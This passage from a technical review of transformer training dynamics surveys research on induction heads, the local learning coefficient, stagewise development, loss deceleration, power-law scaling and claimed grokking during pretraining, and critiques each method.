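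Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The benefit was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A benefit of 0.4 means the model gives the correct 500th token, on average, about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss had a small bump. No change in the learning rate or weight decay was scheduled at that time. Models with only one layer, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump in the benefit.

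In large models, the change comes 1–2% of the way through training, so it looks abrupt on a plot of the whole run. But the models were trained on as much text during the change as before it.

Timing alone is weak evidence of a cause, especially for the large models, which the researchers measured at only 15 points in training. Two experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, they changed the attention mechanism so that a single head could look up tokens by what came before them. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner than unmodified ones. In the other, they removed heads from small trained models and found that, in models without MLP layers, almost all of the benefit from earlier text came from induction heads. They did not repeat this with their largest models, and they warn that those models may have learned a more general skill during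 the same period of training, such as how to combine layers.

For small models, this is good evidence of a new stage, because their predictions came to depend on a mechanism they had previously lacked. Some predictions got worse. For example, when "Mrs Potter" first appeared in a passage that had already mentioned Mrs Dursley, the models gave "Potter" a lower probability after the change than before.

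*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar switch on an artificial task. Before a sudden drop in loss, a small transformer relied on the first layer's direct connection to the output. After the drop, it reached 99.99% accuracy, and cutting that connection lowered accuracy only to 99.98%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weights of a simplified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional space during training. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head, and the time it took to form grew with the square of the input length.

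### The local learning coefficient

Olsson and colleagues knew which circuit to look for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find stages without that knowledge. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights.

Take a single weight w, and ask which values keep the loss within ε of its minimum:

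- If the loss is w², the range of acceptable values has a width of 2√ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the range 10 times narrower. The width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is ½.
- If the loss is w⁴, the range narrows only about threefold, and the coefficient is ¼.
- If the loss doesn't depend on w, the range doesn't narrow at all, and the coefficient is 0.

The coefficients of independent weights add up. A higher total means the network depends on more of its weights, or depends more on their precise values, so the coefficient also measures the network's complexity.

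Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real network. Hoogland and colleagues varied the weights randomly near their current values and measured how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means that many nearby settings are almost as good. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in training has not reached. The estimates were still stable as long as the weights stayed close to the values where the sampling started, but the researchers describe the reason as an open problem.

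The link to stages comes from a theorem in Bayesian statistics. With n training examples, the best region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + coefficient × ln n

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient 10 higher. The Bayesian posterior favors the simpler solution until there are about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one after that. This suggests that a network might settle at one level of complexity before moving to the next. But gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the theorem is a reason to look for plateaus in the coefficient, not proof that they separate stages.

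Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no MLP layers for 50,000 steps. They placed a boundary wherever the coefficient levelled off and examined what the model had learned between boundaries.

| Steps | Change in coefficient | Change in loss | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | +26.4 | −2.33 | Which token tends to follow each token |
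| 900–6,500 | +22.5 | −1.22 | To use position, and common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −1.6 | −0.18 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | +8.6 | −0.40 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | +1.8 | −0.34 | No clear change found |

They repeated the training with five seeds. The first four stages appeared in every run, but in three runs the last stage split in two.

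A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It went through the same five stages with all five random seeds. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its loss fell by only 0.12 while the coefficient fell by 56. During that time it became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. Standard measures of the loss's curvature did not detect three of the four boundaries between stages.

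The boundaries between stages still depend on the researchers' choices. Hoogland and colleagues list the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how close to zero the slope must be to count as level, and whether they measure the slope against time or its logarithm. With these settings fixed, software can find the boundaries without further judgement, but different settings could give a different number of stages.

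### Stages from components that depend on one another

Dependencies between components may explain the same stages more simply. The model can't learn many common three-token sequences until it can use position, and an induction head is useless until another head supplies the label for the previous token. Such dependencies produce S-curves, as in the earlier examples with products of weights. A stage would then appear whenever a new component became useful, and explaining it wouldn't require a theory of complexity.

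Two findings fit this explanation well. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism in a way that in effect supplied one of the two components in advance, and the ability appeared sooner.

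This weakens the case that the boundaries between stages are sharp, or that the coefficient drives the change. The stages are still real, since a model that first relies on pairs of tokens and later copies from earlier text has changed its method, whatever the cause. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and leave the causal question to future work. A direct test would be to supply the previous-token labels from the start of training. If dependence between components sets the boundaries, the third stage should then shrink or disappear.

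The explanation also suggests that stages may be less distinct in large models, which learn many more components of very different sizes. The components' S-curves can overlap until the total looks smooth. Researchers might still use the coefficient to decide where to look, since they can estimate it without knowing which circuit is forming.

### Dividing runs automatically and following single tokens

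In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), Hu and colleagues use another method that divides a run without judging curves by eye, a hidden Markov model that sorts checkpoints into separate states. They fit it to a few summaries of the weights because a model of the weights themselves would have to estimate how every pair varies together, and a network with 3 million weights has about 4.5 trillion pairs. They chose separate states because earlier studies, including those by Nanda and colleagues and by Olsson and colleagues, had described training that way. The method handles hidden progress poorly, because in a standard hidden Markov model the chance of leaving a state is the same at every checkpoint, however close the network is to a change.

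Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed individual tokens rather than states. They trained five models with 124 million weights on the same 5.1 billion tokens, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. They measured the loss on each of a million tokens from unseen text at 222 checkpoints per run.

At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. Around step 1,000, their predictions came closest to those of a program that uses only the overall frequency of each token. Later, they came closest to those of programs that use the previous one, two, three and then four tokens. This sequence resembles the early stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a much smaller model, but the similarity to each program rose and fell gradually.

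The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, although the average over all the text fell smoothly. The curves were also highly repeatable, with a typical token's curve in one run closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Chang and colleagues argue that the examples in a batch can't explain a sudden change that occurs at about the same step in differently shuffled runs. They reason that something in the model must have reached a certain state first, and conclude that some abilities depend on earlier ones.

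Repeatable timing shows that a change is systematic, but not that one skill depends on another. In the two-layer linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, a weak mode rises late in every run because it grows slowly, and it would do so even if the network never learned the strong one. Intervening on the earlier skill could test whether the later one depends on it.

A drop in a single token's loss also may not mean that the model has learned to predict it. Chang and colleagues examined 122 very unlikely tokens that seemed to be among the earliest learned. For most of them, the loss reached its lowest point in the first 1,000 steps and then rose. For 96%, the model never beat random guessing by more than 5%.

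### A break in the total loss

Sometimes the average loss does have a visible break. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, plotted loss against training steps with both axes logarithmic. The curves looked like two straight lines, a steep one followed by a shallow one. They call the bend "loss deceleration" and describe the shallow line as

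L(T) ≈ L_d·(t_d/T)^r

where T is the training step, t_d and L_d are the step and loss at the break, and r is the steepness afterwards. They trained models with 14 to 472 million weights and also fitted two larger models from the OLMo family.

| Model size | Loss at the break | Step of the break | Fall in loss per doubling of steps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.9% |
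| 144 million | 3.25 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 4,600 | 2.4% |
| 7 billion (OLMo) | 2.64 | 4,600 | 3.6% |

Their explanation is that the model enters a period of "zero-sum learning", in which an update that helps with some tokens hurts others. The change in average loss over an interval equals M(1 − D), where M is the average size of the change per token and D is the share that cancels out. During the break, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which slowed progress by a factor of 1.5. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which slowed it by a factor of 10.

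This calculation traces the slowdown to cancellation between the tokens' gradients, but it doesn't show that a new kind of learning began. A model with one weight x and two tokens, whose losses are ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², shows why. If x starts at 10, gradient descent takes it towards zero along a single exponential. While x is above 1, both gradients push it down, so nothing cancels. Below 1 they push in opposite directions, and half of their combined magnitude cancels at x = 0.5, and 90% at x = 0.1. Interference therefore starts at a definite moment even though the time constant never changes. We should expect some increase in interference whenever a model approaches the best compromise between its examples.

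The learning-rate schedule also affects the break. The break comes later in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, which Mircea and colleagues attribute to the larger model's longer warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. During a linear warm-up, the accumulated learning rate grows with the square of the number of steps, so a power law in accumulated learning rate looks up to twice as steep as it does later when plotted against steps. This effect is too small to produce a very large change in slope, but a fair test for a break should still measure training by accumulated learning rate.

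### Breaks that the total loss hides

Conversely, a smooth average does not prove that nothing sudden happened. Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by the direction in which the weights moved, using the directions in which the loss curved most steeply at successive checkpoints.

In their addition network, the average loss flattened at about step 1,000. Of the token groups they found with this method, 35.5% had their typical breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the groups based on the ordinary loss. In the purest group for carrying a digit, 97% of the tokens required a carry, compared with at most 51% with the ordinary loss. They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group had a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that follow a comma.

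The groups are good evidence that the average mixes skills with different histories, but the evidence that each skill arrived suddenly is weaker. The researchers define a breakthrough as the step at which a curve accelerates most, and even a curve that changes gently has such a step. A sharp fall along one direction can also coincide with a rise along another, so the model's actual loss on the token hardly changes. In the Wikipedia model, some pairs of groups moved in opposite ways along the same direction. To show that a hidden breakthrough is a new ability, researchers would need to find a matching change in what the model can do.

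The method also needs very frequent checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the addition network every 20 steps, which may be impractical for large models.

### Smooth power laws

The loss curve of a language model can be smooth without hiding any sudden steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derive a power law from the softmax function and cross-entropy loss alone. Their theory applies when the model has to learn confident predictions, which require large differences between logits. Let b be the typical spread of the logits and T the accumulated learning rate. In outline, the argument is:

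1. When b is large, the model is unsure only about inputs for which the leading answers have nearly equal scores. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/b, and so is the loss.
2. The slope of 1/b is −1/b², so gradient descent increases b at a rate proportional to 1/b².
3. It follows that b³ grows in proportion to T, so b grows as T^(1/3) and the loss falls as T^(−1/3).

Halving the remaining loss therefore takes eight times as much training. The result requires the logits to be large but still much smaller than the target logits, and it doesn't require many skills or a power law in the data. In the simple model that Liu and colleagues studied, the loss followed a nearly exponential curve when the target predictions were not confident. The theory also gives an exponential curve when the model is very close to its target.

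Liu and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to saved copies of the Pythia models and found exponents close to 1/3. After they subtracted the floors, the curves for different model sizes nearly coincided. OLMo models gave similar results. The assumed floor greatly affects the estimated exponent. They note that an influential early estimate, which assumed a floor of zero, was 0.095, while a later estimate with a floor was 0.28.

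The internal evidence supports the derivation only in part. The spread of the logits in Pythia grew at about the predicted rate at first, but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling. Liu and colleagues think the weights were then changing direction instead of size. They saw the same in their simple model with weight decay, but have no derivation for that case. The early part of training also doesn't follow the power law, so the fits can't rule out the break that Mircea and colleagues found there. A better comparison would fit both formulas to the same runs, with the same measure of training time and a floor in each.

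*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* describes another way a smooth curve can arise. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The experiments used 1,024 features and squared error. Without superposition, the network learned common features before rare ones, and the power-law exponent depended on the data. For one set of feature frequencies the exponent was 1/11, which means that halving the loss would take 2,048 times as much training. With superposition, the network learned all the features in parallel, and the exponent was about 1 for every distribution tested. The paper measures this exponent but does not derive it, and the value is well above the exponent of about 1/3 for Pythia.

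Learning features in sequence, learning them in parallel, and growth in a single quantity can therefore all produce a power law. In each case, no single time constant describes the whole curve, and the fitted value depends on where the analyst places the window, as it does with mixtures of rates. For example, if the loss above its floor falls as t^(−1/3) at a constant learning rate, its local time constant is 3t.

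### Claims of grokking during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. During this phase, changes inside the model can precede new abilities, as they do in grokking. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which attention patterns that follow grammar appeared during a sharp drop in loss, before accuracy on a grammar test improved. In another study they cite, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance had plateaued. But Barez and colleagues find no proof that the numerical results from grokking experiments apply to large-scale pretraining, where the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data are different.

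Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim to have found grokking itself in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and four subject areas, with 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples in each area. They counted a training sample as memorised once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed near its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on standard benchmarks.

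The model reached low loss on different text at different times, and its benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after it had memorised enough of the text. The researchers then looked for what they call local grokking. They grouped training samples by when the model memorised them, and test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then paired training groups with test groups of similar content. In each pair they show, test accuracy jumped well after the training loss had levelled off.

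The grouping itself produces much of this pattern. Suppose a model masters a benchmark's questions one at a time, at an even rate, so that overall accuracy rises in a straight line. If all the questions that became reliably correct at step 300,000 are grouped together, the group's accuracy will jump at that step. That jump is not evidence of how the model learned. Li and colleagues also concentrated on text that the model memorised early, which leaves more time for a delay. The grouping does not automatically produce their finding that later-memorised groups had longer delays, but their mathematics example has only four pairs.

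The word "memorised" is also doubtful here. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, during a single pass through the training data, the model can have a low loss on a passage it has not yet seen. In that case, the low loss already reflects generalisation.

They also propose measuring progress by the routes that texts take through the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small subnetworks. As training went on, different texts took increasingly similar routes through these subnetworks, even after the loss on them had levelled off. Measures of these routes correlated strongly with benchmark scores, but with ten checkpoints, almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

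*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* uses a design closer to the original experiment. It tests early checkpoints of models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on five kinds of grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. It splits the test sentences by whether their critical phrase appeared word for word in the training text. A grokking-like delay would mean that the models succeed first on the phrases that appeared in training and later on the others. To check that any gap between the two groups is not an accident of the split, the paper compares it with gaps between random groups of the same sizes.

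Unlike the grouping in OLMoE, this one doesn't depend on when the model learned each item, so the grouping itself can't create a delay. But the model may have met the same grammatical rule in other phrases, so the second group isn't new in the way held-out equations are. Phrases that occur in the training text are also likely to contain more common words, and Chang and colleagues found that models learn common words and sequences earlier. Random groups don't control for this. A stricter comparison would match exposed and unexposed phrases for word frequency, or retrain the model after removing chosen phrases from the training text.
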